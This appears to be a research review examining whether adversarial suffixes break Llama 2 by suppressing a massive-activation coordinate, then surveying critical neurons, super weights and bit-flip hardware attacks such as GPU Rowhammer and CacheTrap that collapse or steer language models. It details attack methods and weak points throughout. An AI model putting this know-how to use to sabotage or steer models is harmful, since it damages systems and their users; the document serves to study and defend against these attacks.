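Setting coordinate 2100 to zero makes the larger Llama 2 model write nonsense. Some suffixes that a search program optimised to lower the coordinate's value have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that a suffix "effectively" sets the neuron to 0 and the model then produces gibberish. But they do not report measuring the coordinate during an attack, and the model's design gives a reason to doubt that the suffixes work this way.

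### The objection from the causal mask

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Zeroing the coordinate breaks the model because it removes the value at the first token.
2. A suffix cannot change any value at the first token.
3. So a suffix cannot break the model in the way that zeroing does.

This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested a suffix. Sun and colleagues found that coordinate 2100 is huge only at the first token, and that the model collapses when that value and the one at coordinate 4743 are set to zero. The inference also relies on the causal mask, which prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones.

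An example with invented numbers shows how the mask limits the search. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, with values of 30, 2 and 1 at the target coordinate, and the suffix adds two tokens with values of 3 and 4. The squares add up to 930, and no suffix can reduce the 905 that comes from the prompt's tokens. A perfect search would lower the suffix's part from 25 to 0 and fully meet its own objective, but the 30 would remain. Casper's ablation brings the whole sum to 0.

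The imbalance is far greater in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the search lowers coordinate 2533 after the second layer, the point where massive activations first appear. The smallest of the four massive activations that Sun and colleagues measured was 477, so the first token alone adds about 228,000 or more to the sum of squares. Coordinate 2533 doesn't regularly exceed 6 at ordinary tokens. Even if it reached 6 at every token of a 20-token suffix, the suffix would add only 720, or about 0.3 percent of the total.

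This model also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, but the suffix cannot affect those either, because the system prompt comes before the user's question and already contains both.

In the smaller model, a suffix has very little room to lower the coordinate, which is already small at ordinary tokens. The model works normally with these small values in every normal prompt, so it's hard to see how slightly smaller ones at the suffix tokens could cause a collapse. The case is less clear for the 13-billion-parameter model, because its search lowers the coordinate after the third layer, one layer before the massive activations form.

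### How firm the mask is

The second premise depends on the software as well as the design, since a programming error could let later tokens affect earlier ones. Kim, Hong and colleagues tested for this in *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026). They ran a model on 48 random tokens, replaced only the last one, ran it again, and compared the hidden states of the other 47 tokens after every layer.

No numbers changed in the ordinary attention models the researchers tested, including SmolLM2-135M, which uses the same architecture as Llama. To check that the test could detect a leak, they also planted 24 faults in each of eight models, and the test identified the right layer for all 192. It also found real leaks in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both combine attention with another mechanism that processes text in chunks. The error was in the code for that mechanism, which Llama 2 doesn't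 have.

One exception does involve attention. In *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026) studied a method that speeds up attention by using 8-bit numbers, with 32 neighbouring tokens sharing a scale. One large value among the later tokens makes the scale coarser, and a small value at an earlier token may then round to zero. The later token has an attention share of zero but still changes the earlier result. With 16-bit numbers, changing later tokens had no effect on earlier outputs.

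Even the 8-bit version wouldn't help this attack, because the leak stays within a group of 32 tokens. Llama 2's system prompt alone is longer than that, so the suffix and the first token would be in different groups. The second premise therefore seems to hold, and a defender of the 2023 explanation has to challenge the first.

### Where else the coordinate could matter

Casper zeroed coordinate 2100 at every token, so some of the damage may have come from tokens that a suffix can affect. These include the suffix itself, the marker that closes the user's turn, and every token of the answer. The closing marker is especially important because the model predicts the first word of the answer from the hidden state there. If the model depends on a certain value of coordinate 2100 at that marker, a suffix could break the model without changing the start of the prompt.

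This remains possible for the 13-billion-parameter model. Casper found that the coordinate mattered most after the second and third layers, before the massive activation exists. Nobody has published the coordinate's values at each token in those layers, so they could be moderately large at every token, and the model could need all of them. However, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of medium-sized values in a later layer and saw no damage, which suggests that the model can usually work without an ordinary value.

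Experimenters could test the first premise by zeroing the coordinate only at the first token, then only at the other tokens, and comparing the answers. If the model wrote nonsense in the first case and normal English in the second, the premise would hold. The opposite result would remove the objection, because all the values that mattered would be at later tokens, and the suffix could change some of them.

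Another reply is that the first token's influence can change even if its value stays the same. The first token is an attention sink, and later tokens receive more or less of its nearly constant vector depending on the other tokens' scores. In the earlier example, the first token scored 0.5 against −4 for each of nine others and got 91 percent of the attention. If the suffix adds one token that also scores 0.5, each of the two gets about 48 percent, so later tokens receive only about half as much of the first token's vector.

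This would make the suffix an attack on the system that coordinate 2100 belongs to, and the mask does not prevent it. There is some evidence that such a competing token can appear late in a prompt in Llama 2.

### Repeated words and new attention sinks

If a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, it often drifts into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to attention sinks. Their main example is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where a sink normally forms in three steps:

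1. In the first layer, the attention heads favour tokens other than the one they are updating.
2. The first token has no other token to attend to, so it attends to itself. This gives it an unusual hidden state, which marks it as the first.
3. In the second layer, a few feed-forward neurons respond to that mark and add very large values to the hidden state.

A long run of one word disrupts the second step. Each copy attends mostly to other identical copies, so it ends up with nearly the same hidden state as a lone first token. Yona and colleagues also proved that, as the number of copies grows, the last one becomes indistinguishable from a prompt of that word alone. The feed-forward neurons then respond to the copies too, making them sinks. When the researchers zeroed these neurons, the hidden states shrank at both the true first token and the repeats.

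Text late in a prompt can therefore activate the mechanism that normally acts on the first token, and degrade the model's output. This is the best evidence that the causal mask doesn't protect the model completely. But a word had to be repeated about 1,000 times in this model, compared with 450 in the first Llama and 4,000 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Repeating some words, such as "bit" and "dust", didn't create sinks at all. The suffixes in the attack study, by contrast, are a line or two of mixed fragments.

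Yona and colleagues did look for a shorter version of the attack. They found that the first layer uses a particular attention head for each group of tokens, and that different tokens from one group can have much the same effect on that head as exact repeats. In their two examples, the pairs "Sch Com" and "elements description", all four tokens had unusually large hidden states after the second layer. They give values only for the pairs themselves, so the examples don't show what such a pair would do after a long prompt. They also did not measure how often this version of the attack succeeds.

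A bigger difficulty is that the search in the attack study works against new sinks in the smaller Llama 2. A token in this model becomes a sink by acquiring huge values at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and the search favours small values at 2533. A new sink in the suffix would add hundreds of thousands to the sum of squares, so the program would reject that candidate in favour of almost any other. If the suffixes for this model create sinks of the usual kind, they do so despite the search. For the larger model, the search uses hidden states from one layer too early to detect a sink forming, so it neither favours nor clearly prevents one.

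New sinks also don't reliably lead to nonsense. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) altered images so that models describing them would develop extra sink tokens. The descriptions stayed fluent but had up to 10.9 percent more sentences mentioning things that weren't in the picture. The repeated-word failures look different. After many copies of "poem", the first Llama kept repeating "rhyming" in one example and wrote readable but repetitive paragraphs about the United States in the 19th century in another. An endless row of brackets could be the same kind of failure, but single letters in alphabetical order are a less obvious match.

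### Other routes to nonsense

The suffixes printed in the attack study suggest a simpler explanation, which is that they interfere with the model's chat format. Llama 2's format puts a short marker in square brackets at the start and end of each user message, and the model relies on these markers to tell the user's words from its own. Two of the three suffixes that Zhao and colleagues print for the 13-billion-parameter model contain the letters of that marker, surrounded by stray symbols. A damaged marker in the middle of a message might make the model mistake whose turn it is and continue the odd text instead of answering the question.

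*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a similar effect, in which optimised strings leave a bracket open and the model's reply begins by closing it, as if still completing the user's message. All three nonsense replies that Zhao and colleagues print for the larger Llama 2 begin with a bracket, and at least two of the suffixes contain unclosed brackets. The sample is small, and a damaged marker can't be the whole explanation, because the suffix used for the question about planes contains no fragment of the marker. Even so, continuation of the code-like text explains the form of these replies better than a failing coordinate does.

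The 2024 work also produced gibberish in Llama 2 without targeting an internal value. It searched for 64 tokens that would make the 7-billion-parameter chat model write "Hello There" 24 times. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019, because once the repetition had taken the model out of its usual chat format, the text turned to gibberish and didn't stop. The search lowered the loss by making the chosen phrase more likely, and the gibberish was a side effect.

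Optimised strings may simply tend to make models produce meaningless text. In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) used a similar search, which targeted no neuron either, on a model that refines its whole answer at once. Nonsensical, unrelated and repetitive answers were much more common when they added suffixes than when they changed the words of the prompt. That model has no causal mask and works quite differently from Llama 2, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

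These explanations also have a weakness, because most of the searches in the attack study failed even though each presumably ended with a strange-looking string. If strangeness were enough, more of them should have worked. The value of the coordinate could still be what distinguishes the suffixes that worked from those that didn't.

### The measurements that are missing

Three results that the attack study doesn't report would help to separate these explanations.

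| Missing result | Expected if the suffix works through coordinate 2100 | Expected if it works in another way |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate's value at each token, with and without the suffix | Clearly lower at the suffix or later tokens when the answer is nonsense | No consistent relation between the value and nonsense |
| Answers after random suffixes of equal length | Mostly normal, unless the random text also lowers the coordinate | Possibly nonsense nearly as often |
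| Answers after suffixes optimised against another coordinate | Mostly normal, unless they also lower coordinate 2100 | Nonsense about as often |

Comparing the attack with random suffixes would not be enough to show that it works through the neuron. If random suffixes never caused nonsense, that would show that the optimisation matters, but not why. A 1,000-step search may drift towards rare tokens and broken code whatever value it is minimising, and such tokens could confuse the model by themselves. Suffixes optimised against a different coordinate would go through the same process and end up similarly strange, so they are the better comparison, provided that zeroing that coordinate does almost no damage.

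Zhao and colleagues probably already had some of the relevant data, because the loss the program computes at every step measures the size of the coordinate. They could have compared the final loss of searches that produced nonsense with that of searches that didn't. If a low value causes the collapse, the successful searches should have ended with a lower loss, at least among prompts of similar length. With 25 prompts per model, this check would be rough, but it would need no new experiments.

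Even a clear relation wouldn't show that the fall in coordinate 2100 causes the damage. A suffix changes thousands of values at each of its tokens, so coordinate 2100 could fall along with many others, one of which is the actual cause.

### Putting the value back

The decisive experiment would keep the suffix and undo only its effect on the coordinate. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it could work like this:

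1. Run the model on a question followed by ordinary text of the same length as the suffix. Record coordinate 2100 after the third layer, from the start of the added text onwards.
2. Replace the ordinary text with a suffix that is known to produce nonsense.
3. Run the model again, but overwrite coordinate 2100 at each of those tokens with the recorded value. Leave all the other coordinates as the suffix has made them, and keep doing this for the tokens of the answer.
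4. Read the answer.

Suppose the coordinate is about 4 at each token of the ordinary text and falls to 0.5 with the suffix. The experimenter sets it back to 4 and leaves the other 5,119 coordinates at the values the suffix gave them. If the model's output makes sense again, the suffix was working through the coordinate. If the model still writes brackets, the low value wasn't necessary for the failure.

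The reverse experiment would show whether the low values are sufficient to cause the collapse. The experimenter keeps the ordinary text and replaces the coordinate's values with the 0.5s. If the output collapses, lowering the coordinate can cause the collapse without any strange text in the prompt. Ideally, both effects would appear, and neither would appear when the procedure is repeated with another coordinate.

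Work on repeated words tested whether a neuron was responsible in a way that has not been done for coordinate 2100. Yona and colleagues overwrote one feed-forward neuron of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at every token after the first, using the neuron's value at the second token, which is normally not a sink. In their examples, this stopped the model from drifting away from the repeated word. They left the first token unchanged, which preserved the useful sink there. Llama 2's scores on five standard tests barely changed. Four rose by at most about one percentage point, and one fell by about 0.2 points.

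The experiment would be easy to do, since anyone can download Llama 2, each successful suffix needs only a few runs, and the attack study found just a handful of successful suffixes per model. It would be worth testing all of them, because different suffixes may work in different ways. It wouldn't be surprising if the output made sense again for some suffixes but not for others.

The evidence that the suffix works through the coordinate is weak in the 7-billion-parameter model, because a suffix can hardly change the quantity that the search measures. The question is still open for the 13-billion-parameter model. There the search lowers something that Casper found to be important, but it isn't yet known why it is important at that layer, and lowering it may or may not be what turns the answer into nonsense.

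### Why a suffix works on new prompts

A suffix can transfer to new prompts given to the same model, or to a different model. Zhao and colleagues tested only transfer to new prompts, and reported that suffixes caused nonsense on 62 to 70 percent of them. They called the reason for this transfer a mystery, and so does the website for Casper. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) described a large study of suffixes made for another purpose in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They found both kinds of transfer, and also suffixes that failed on their own prompt but worked on others.

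If the suffixes do work through coordinate 2100, that would explain why they transfer to new prompts. The massive activation at that coordinate is almost the same in every text, and the model depends on it for every answer, so anything that disables it should break the model whatever the question is. But this explanation requires the suffixes to work through the coordinate, and the causal mask casts doubt on that. The transfer can't be used as evidence that they do, because other explanations would also account for it.

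One reason the suffix transfers between questions is the way the search works. The suffix can influence only its own part of the loss, and that part depends mainly on the suffix itself. The question can affect it only through attention in the first two or three layers, where the suffix tokens also attend to each other and to the system prompt, which never changes. So a suffix that lowers the coordinate at its own tokens after one question will probably lower it about as much after another.

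This explains why the low value would carry over to new prompts, but not why the nonsense does. About a third of new prompts still got a meaningful answer. If the coordinate is about equally low at the suffix tokens in every case, its value there can't explain why some prompts produce nonsense and others don't. Something about the question, such as its length or how strongly it calls for a refusal, would have to explain the difference. Recording the coordinate for the 50 test prompts would show whether this is right.

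The position of the suffix may also explain its effect. It comes last before the closing marker, and in some of the tests it is much longer than the question, such as the five-word "Tell me an interesting fact". If the suffix confuses the model about whose turn it is, or looks like code that needs continuing, the question before it may hardly matter.

Some strings work on Llama 2 in almost any context. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* reports 16-token strings that make the 7-billion-parameter chat model end the conversation at once, no matter what text precedes them. Another string made the model repeat its system prompt in 90 percent of trials, including trials with system prompts that the search had not used. None of these searches targeted a coordinate, but they used many different contexts to find strings that would work in all of them, whereas each search in the attack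 study used a single prompt.

*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) is closer to the attack study in this respect. It altered images to make a model produce extremely long answers, optimising each image with the same question, "What is shown in this image?" When the researchers paired these images with unrelated questions, the answers were still far too long, averaging 158 tokens for one question, 8.6 times the normal length. So an attack made with one prompt can carry over to unrelated prompts even if it doesn't target a single neuron. The effect was weaker with the new questions, since the model often tried to answer them first. An image also gives an attacker much more to work with than a line of text.

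The way the researchers seem to have picked the suffixes may also have raised the reported rates, and some of the nonsense may not be transfer. If an arbitrary string of the same length made the model produce nonsense on, say, 30 percent of prompts, nearly half of the effect would not come from the search.

The suffix most likely transfers because it is long, strange and close to the answer, and because the search for it barely involved the question. These reasons would apply whether or not the coordinate contributes to the failure.

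Testing a suffix made for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Vicuna 13B could show whether it works by lowering coordinate 2100 or by imitating Llama 2's chat markers. Vicuna descends from that Llama 2 model, has its important coordinate at the same place, and splits text into the same tokens, but its chat format marks the turns with ordinary words instead of bracketed markers. A suffix that works by lowering the coordinate should lower it in Vicuna too and often break that model as well, while one that works by imitating the markers should do noticeably worse there. Zhao and colleagues had suffixes for both models but report testing each only on the model it was made for.

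## How few neurons or weights it takes to break other models

Zhao and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 and one of its descendants. Later researchers looked for similarly vital parts in many other models by setting internal values or weights to zero and measuring the damage. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, they found a set of 3 to 45 units whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold.

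### Masking units in order of sensitivity

Nobody can test every combination of units in a large model, so the search ranks them first:

1. Run the model on a 30-token text from Wikipedia and record the value of every unit.
2. Add random noise to the tokens' vectors, run the model again, and record how much each unit changes. Average the change over 100 noisy versions.
3. Rank the units by their average change. Set the top one to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and continue until perplexity on the text is ten times its normal value.

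The researchers then measured the damage on WikiText. These are six of the 21 models:

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10^21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

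A larger model isn't necessarily safer or more fragile. The smallest Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters, also needed three units.

The perplexity rise of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" in the abstract is for Gemma-7B, not the 72-billion-parameter model mentioned in the same sentence. The larger model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. Both models are useless afterwards, but in different ways. Guessing uniformly at random gives a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, which is a few hundred thousand at most. Gemma-7B can only reach 10^21 by giving the correct tokens far less probability than random guessing would.

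The count of 45 overstates how fragile Qwen2.5-32B is. Removing those units raises its perplexity only about 14-fold, and when the researchers required a hundredfold rise, the search passed 1,000 units without reaching it. For Gemma-7B, removing three units was enough at every threshold they tried. The counts may also be too high, because the search removes every unit at the top of the ranking, including any that contribute nothing to the collapse.

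For three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues also ran seven benchmarks, and every score fell to zero. Random guessing would score about 25% on one of them, GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, so a zero means that the scoring program found no usable answers. Some of the scoring was very lenient. The coding test gave credit for any reply that contained code, correct or not, and one mathematics test was scored on signs of reasoning, such as "therefore" or a plus sign. A zero on such tests is good evidence of broken text, but it doesn't show how much knowledge the model retains. In the printed examples, Llama-3.3-70B answers every question with a row of slashes or backslashes.

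### Four units that fail only together

For two of the smaller models, the researchers tested every subset of the four units they had found. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were:

| Units set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

If the effects of removing each unit were independent and multiplied together, removing all four would give a perplexity of about 19.6. Each unit can evidently compensate for the loss of the others until the last one is removed. The larger Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one unit removed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three.

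This resembles what we would expect from massive activations, because the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has two of them and either one is enough to make normalisation shrink the ordinary values.

A scaling test points the same way. The researchers multiplied the seven units of Llama-3.3-70B by various factors instead of removing them:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
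| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.81 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Like coordinate 2100 in Llama 2, these units can lose up to about half their value before the model fails. Reversing their sign did far less harm than removing them. If the units carry massive activations, normalisation would explain the difference, because it depends on squares, so −1,000 shrinks the other coordinates as much as 1,000 does. Some damage remains because reversing the sign also changes the keys and values that attention computes from these units.

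Qin and colleagues, however, say they have ruled out that the units are merely outliers of scale. Their main evidence is that the collapse was the same at 16, 32 and 64 bits per number. This rules out a rounding error but not an outlier of scale, because a massive activation is equally large at any precision. They also report that masking changed the root mean square in the normalisation steps by exactly zero. That is hard to believe if the hidden state changed at all, especially by enough to break the model, so they may have recorded something that doesn't depend on the hidden state, such as the learned scales.

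What they call a neuron also differs from what Zhao and colleagues meant. Most of the critical units are in the matrix that ends a feed-forward block. A unit there appears to be one entry of the vector that a single block adds to the hidden state. A coordinate, by contrast, is the running total of such additions. (The total of 1.1 billion neurons that the researchers give for the 72-billion model fits neither meaning. That model has 80 layers and 8,192 coordinates, which makes about 655,000 of either.)

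A model could therefore depend on a single coordinate without depending on any single unit, if several blocks contribute to that coordinate and any one contribution is enough.

### The weight behind the large value

In many models, a single weight is largely responsible for a massive activation. Yu, Wang and colleagues named it the super weight (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024). They found it in the same kind of matrix as Qin's critical units, usually in an early layer.

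Each entry of a feed-forward block's output is a sum in which the block multiplies every feed-forward neuron by a weight. Suppose there are only three neurons, with values of 0.2, 1,000 and 0.5, and the weights leading to one coordinate are 0.03, 1.5 and −0.02. The sum is 0.006 + 1,500 − 0.01, so a single product supplies practically all of it. Without the weight of 1.5, there would be no massive activation. (The numbers are invented.)

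One run on one prompt is enough to find the weight, because both the neuron's value and the output are unusually large. Yu and colleagues recorded the largest input to this matrix and the largest output from it in each layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, both jump in the third layer. The large input is neuron 7003 and the large output is coordinate 3968, so the candidate is the weight that connects them. The researchers set it to zero and repeated the search until the large values had mostly disappeared. Most models had three or fewer super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six.

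They compared several changes to this Llama model, using seven sets of questions and WikiText:

| Change | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation put back | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the other 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make a weight vital.

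Removing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75 percent, leaving it below the level at which the models in the scaling tests failed. Restoring the activation to its full value recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, according to Yu and colleagues, but perplexity stayed above 700. The weight therefore does more than produce one large value at one token. It also contributes to the same coordinate at every other token, and the experiment did not restore those contributions.

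The damaged model favours common filler words. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the normal model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, the model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0 percent.

Yu and colleagues publish the position of each super weight. For three models, the coordinates can be compared with the massive activations that Sun and colleagues had found earlier:

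| Model | Layer, counted from 1 | Coordinate the super weight writes to | Massive activation there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | second | 2533 | yes |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | fourth | 4743 | yes |
| Mistral 7B | second | 2070 | yes |

The super weight listed for the smaller Llama 2 connects feed-forward neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533, the same coordinate that Casper singled out, and the layer matches too. The vulnerable coordinate in this model therefore has a known source. The chat version has its super weight in the same place.

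The 13-billion-parameter model fits this pattern less well. Its published super weight writes to coordinate 4743, which holds the smaller of the two massive activations. The list has no super weight for coordinate 2100, which holds the larger one. That larger value may come from several moderately large weights, none of which stands out alone. Coordinate 2100 does have another kind of vital parameter, the normalisation scale that the Fudan group changed.

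### Whether there is one decisive neuron

Going by the published positions, the number depends on whether one counts weights, coordinates or feed-forward neurons. In OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, four super weights in four different layers all write to coordinate 269. Phi-3-mini has six super weights, which connect each of two feed-forward neurons to the same three coordinates.

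The four units of Llama-3.2-1B could likewise all contribute to the same one or two coordinates. The subset test rules out a single decisive unit in that model, but not a single decisive coordinate. Zeroing whole coordinates one at a time, as Casper does, would show whether there is one. For now, the safest description is that these models depend on a small group of connected parts, and that which part looks decisive depends on where in the model the experimenter intervenes.

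Both groups also found that the same parts remain vital after further training. Qin and colleagues took the seven units from Llama-3.3-70B and masked the same ones in two older 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Perplexity rose from about 4 to more than 20 million in each. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) extends the finding to two models that describe images, both built on Vicuna. Masking a few chosen feed-forward units made their output collapse, while masking the same number of random units had almost no effect.

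### A replication that chose its weights by size

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag reported in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026) that removing super weights doesn't damage every model. They tested ten models, and perplexity rose sharply in the five for which they used published super weight positions. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and the results for Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B were too large to compute. In the other five (three Llama models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B), removing two weights had a negligible effect.

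For those five models, the researchers had no published positions, so they zeroed the two largest weights instead. This did no harm. Yu and colleagues had already shown that the largest weights are mostly dispensable and that super weights stand out by the spikes they cause. The results therefore show that choosing weights by size doesn't work. Subramanian and colleagues write in their appendix that high magnitude is "not sufficient to identify Super Weights", but their abstract leaves this qualification out.

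Three of the five models that seemed sturdy in the replication also appear in Qin's survey, where all three collapse. Breaking Qwen2.5-1.5B takes 11 units, and breaking Llama-3.2-1B or Llama-3.2-3B takes four. This shows that the three models have critical parts that the replication missed, but it doesn't prove that any of them has a super weight, since a unit depends on thousands of weights. Llama-3.1-8B would be easy to check, because the positions published for Llama-3-8B may well carry over, as the critical units did between the 70-billion-parameter versions.

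The replication also shows that multiple-choice tests can hide the damage. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The test compares the probabilities of four given answers, and the right one can still be the most probable when the model can no longer write a sentence.

### Repairing OLMo-1B

An informal repair experiment on OLMo-1B suggests that a super weight can be replaced. Setting one of the model's two super weights to zero raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. Asked to continue "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the model wrote "the ocean" and then repeated itself. The experimenter then froze the network and trained only a small correction to the row of weights that leads to the same coordinate as the zeroed weight, number 1764. After 400 training steps, perplexity fell to 25.2, and the model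 wrote that Tokyo is in Japan.

The correction spread the old weight's function over dozens of other weights in the row instead of restoring the old weight. Keeping only the correction's 16 largest entries made the model much worse again. Apparently the model needs something to write to that coordinate, but which neuron does so matters less. This result comes from one run on one small model, and measuring the massive activation before and after the repair would make it more convincing.

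### Newer models

In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B and two models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. They multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate how much a small percentage change in the weight would change the model's error. For a weight of 2 with a gradient of 3, a 1 percent increase adds 0.02 to the weight and about 0.06 to the error. A tiny weight can therefore score highly if its gradient is large enough, and even a large weight scores zero if it has no gradient.

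With about 1,500 of the highest- or lowest-scoring weights set to zero, Llama-3.2-3B got almost nothing right on most of the tests. With 8,000 removed, Qwen3-4B answered an arithmetic problem about a boy named Greg by repeating his name. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone left the answer correct. These numbers are far larger than the handful of super weights in older models, but the method does not search for the smallest set. Most of the weights it picked were also in the last layers, so it may have found a different weakness.

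Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each feed-forward block is made up of many smaller networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a report from the company Ceramic AI, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in four such models. All four had suspicious spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel set the candidate weights to zero, which took just three weights in three experts.

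Wesel suggests that routing usually spreads the work too widely for any one weight to become vital, and that Qwen3-MoE is an exception because of how its developers balanced the load between experts. Testing this would require training large models from scratch. The other three models may also have weak points elsewhere, since their spikes did not disappear when the candidate weights were removed. At ordinary settings, the damaged Qwen3-MoE often ended its message immediately and did not usually produce gibberish. Wesel obtained the printed nonsense by making word choice much more random.

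None of these damage tests includes a model released in 2026. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists many suitable ones, including Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 Super and the Qwen series from 3.5 to 3.8. Several are mixtures of experts, for which there is the least evidence. Their weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat Qin's search on them.

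### When a memory chip changes one bit

In the experiments so far, someone deliberately changed their own copy of a model. A memory fault can also change a weight, because computers store weights as strings of bits and a fault can turn a 0 into a 1. Depending on which bit flips, the weight changes slightly or becomes enormously larger.

Random faults usually do little damage. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single random bits in three models during 13 kinds of task, and average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. One of the models was Gemma-7B, which an attack on three well-chosen units can break. However, a small average drop can hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small model, OPT-125M, in which three of every 10,000 bits flipped at random. The model mostly kept working, but its perplexity exceeded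 100 in 26 trials, and the researchers traced some of these collapses to a single bit.

The effect of flipping a single bit depends heavily on which bit is chosen. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods of selecting bits. Each method selected 64 bits per model, which were flipped one at a time. With one method, 61 of the 64 flips each raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from about 8 to over 1,000. None of the bits that method selected in Gemma-2-2B was harmful, but three selected by another method raised that model's perplexity above 1,000.

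The researchers report that 63 of the 64 flips in Llama 2 each cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by between 10 and 50 percent of its normal value. The normal accuracy was 47.1 percent and guessing would score 25 percent, so a 47 percent loss brings the model down to the level of guessing. The first token of the answer was often the same whatever the question, most commonly a line break. Flipping the bits at the same positions also damaged image-reading models built on Llama 2, even though the researchers had not searched those models for weak bits.

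Wang and colleagues simulated the faults in software. Real faults are harder to produce, but researchers have caused them on graphics processors, the chips that run most language models. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that one user of a shared Nvidia A6000 card could cause bit flips in another user's data. A single flip cut a neural network's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 percent. The networks tested were image classifiers (The Hacker News, 2025), so the result is not direct evidence about chatbots. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, a later attack also works on some cards that use error correction, although its developers found no flips in two other types of memory, HBM and GDDR7.

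### Damage and control

An attacker who only wants to break a model can use any change that pushes it out of its normal range. Making the model give a particular false answer is harder, because the rest of it has to keep working. The repeated line breaks from the damaged Llama 2 count only as damage, since the attacker didn't choose them.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) report that flipping a single bit could steer the answers of five open models towards a category the attacker had chosen. The bit was in the keys and values of earlier tokens, which a model saves during a conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The researchers emulated the fault and left the prompt and the weights unchanged. The models worked normally when the bit wasn't flipped, so this fits the definition of a Trojan much better than coordinate 2100 does. But the tasks were classifications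 with a short list of possible answers, and making a model choose one of those is much easier than dictating a paragraph.

Physical faults make control less reliable because the memory may also flip other bits. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) describes a way to plan for these stray flips, which achieved close to 90 percent success on two small image classifiers. In October 2026, CNN reported on new research into hardware attacks that make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Control through hardware therefore now extends beyond image classifiers, but the strongest published evidence for single faults in language models still concerns damaging the model or changing short labels in its output.

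### Damage from inside and damage through the prompt

It would be easy to conclude that a model which fails when three numbers become zero must also be easy to break with text. But the attacks differ in what they can change, and for how long:

| | Damaged weight | Damaged stored attention data | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to alter the running copy | A way to alter its memory during a conversation | A way to add text to a prompt |
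| Tokens it can affect | All | Those that the model processes after the fault | The suffix and later tokens |
| Who notices | Everyone using that copy | The user of that conversation | Anyone whose prompt contains the suffix |
| How long it lasts | Until someone reloads the weights | Until the model discards the stored data | While the suffix is in the text |

The causal mask stops a suffix from altering the saved key of the first token, but it doesn't protect that key from a fault in memory. Someone with access to the network can also set one value to exactly zero and leave the rest unchanged, whereas text changes thousands of values together, and only in combinations that the weights allow.

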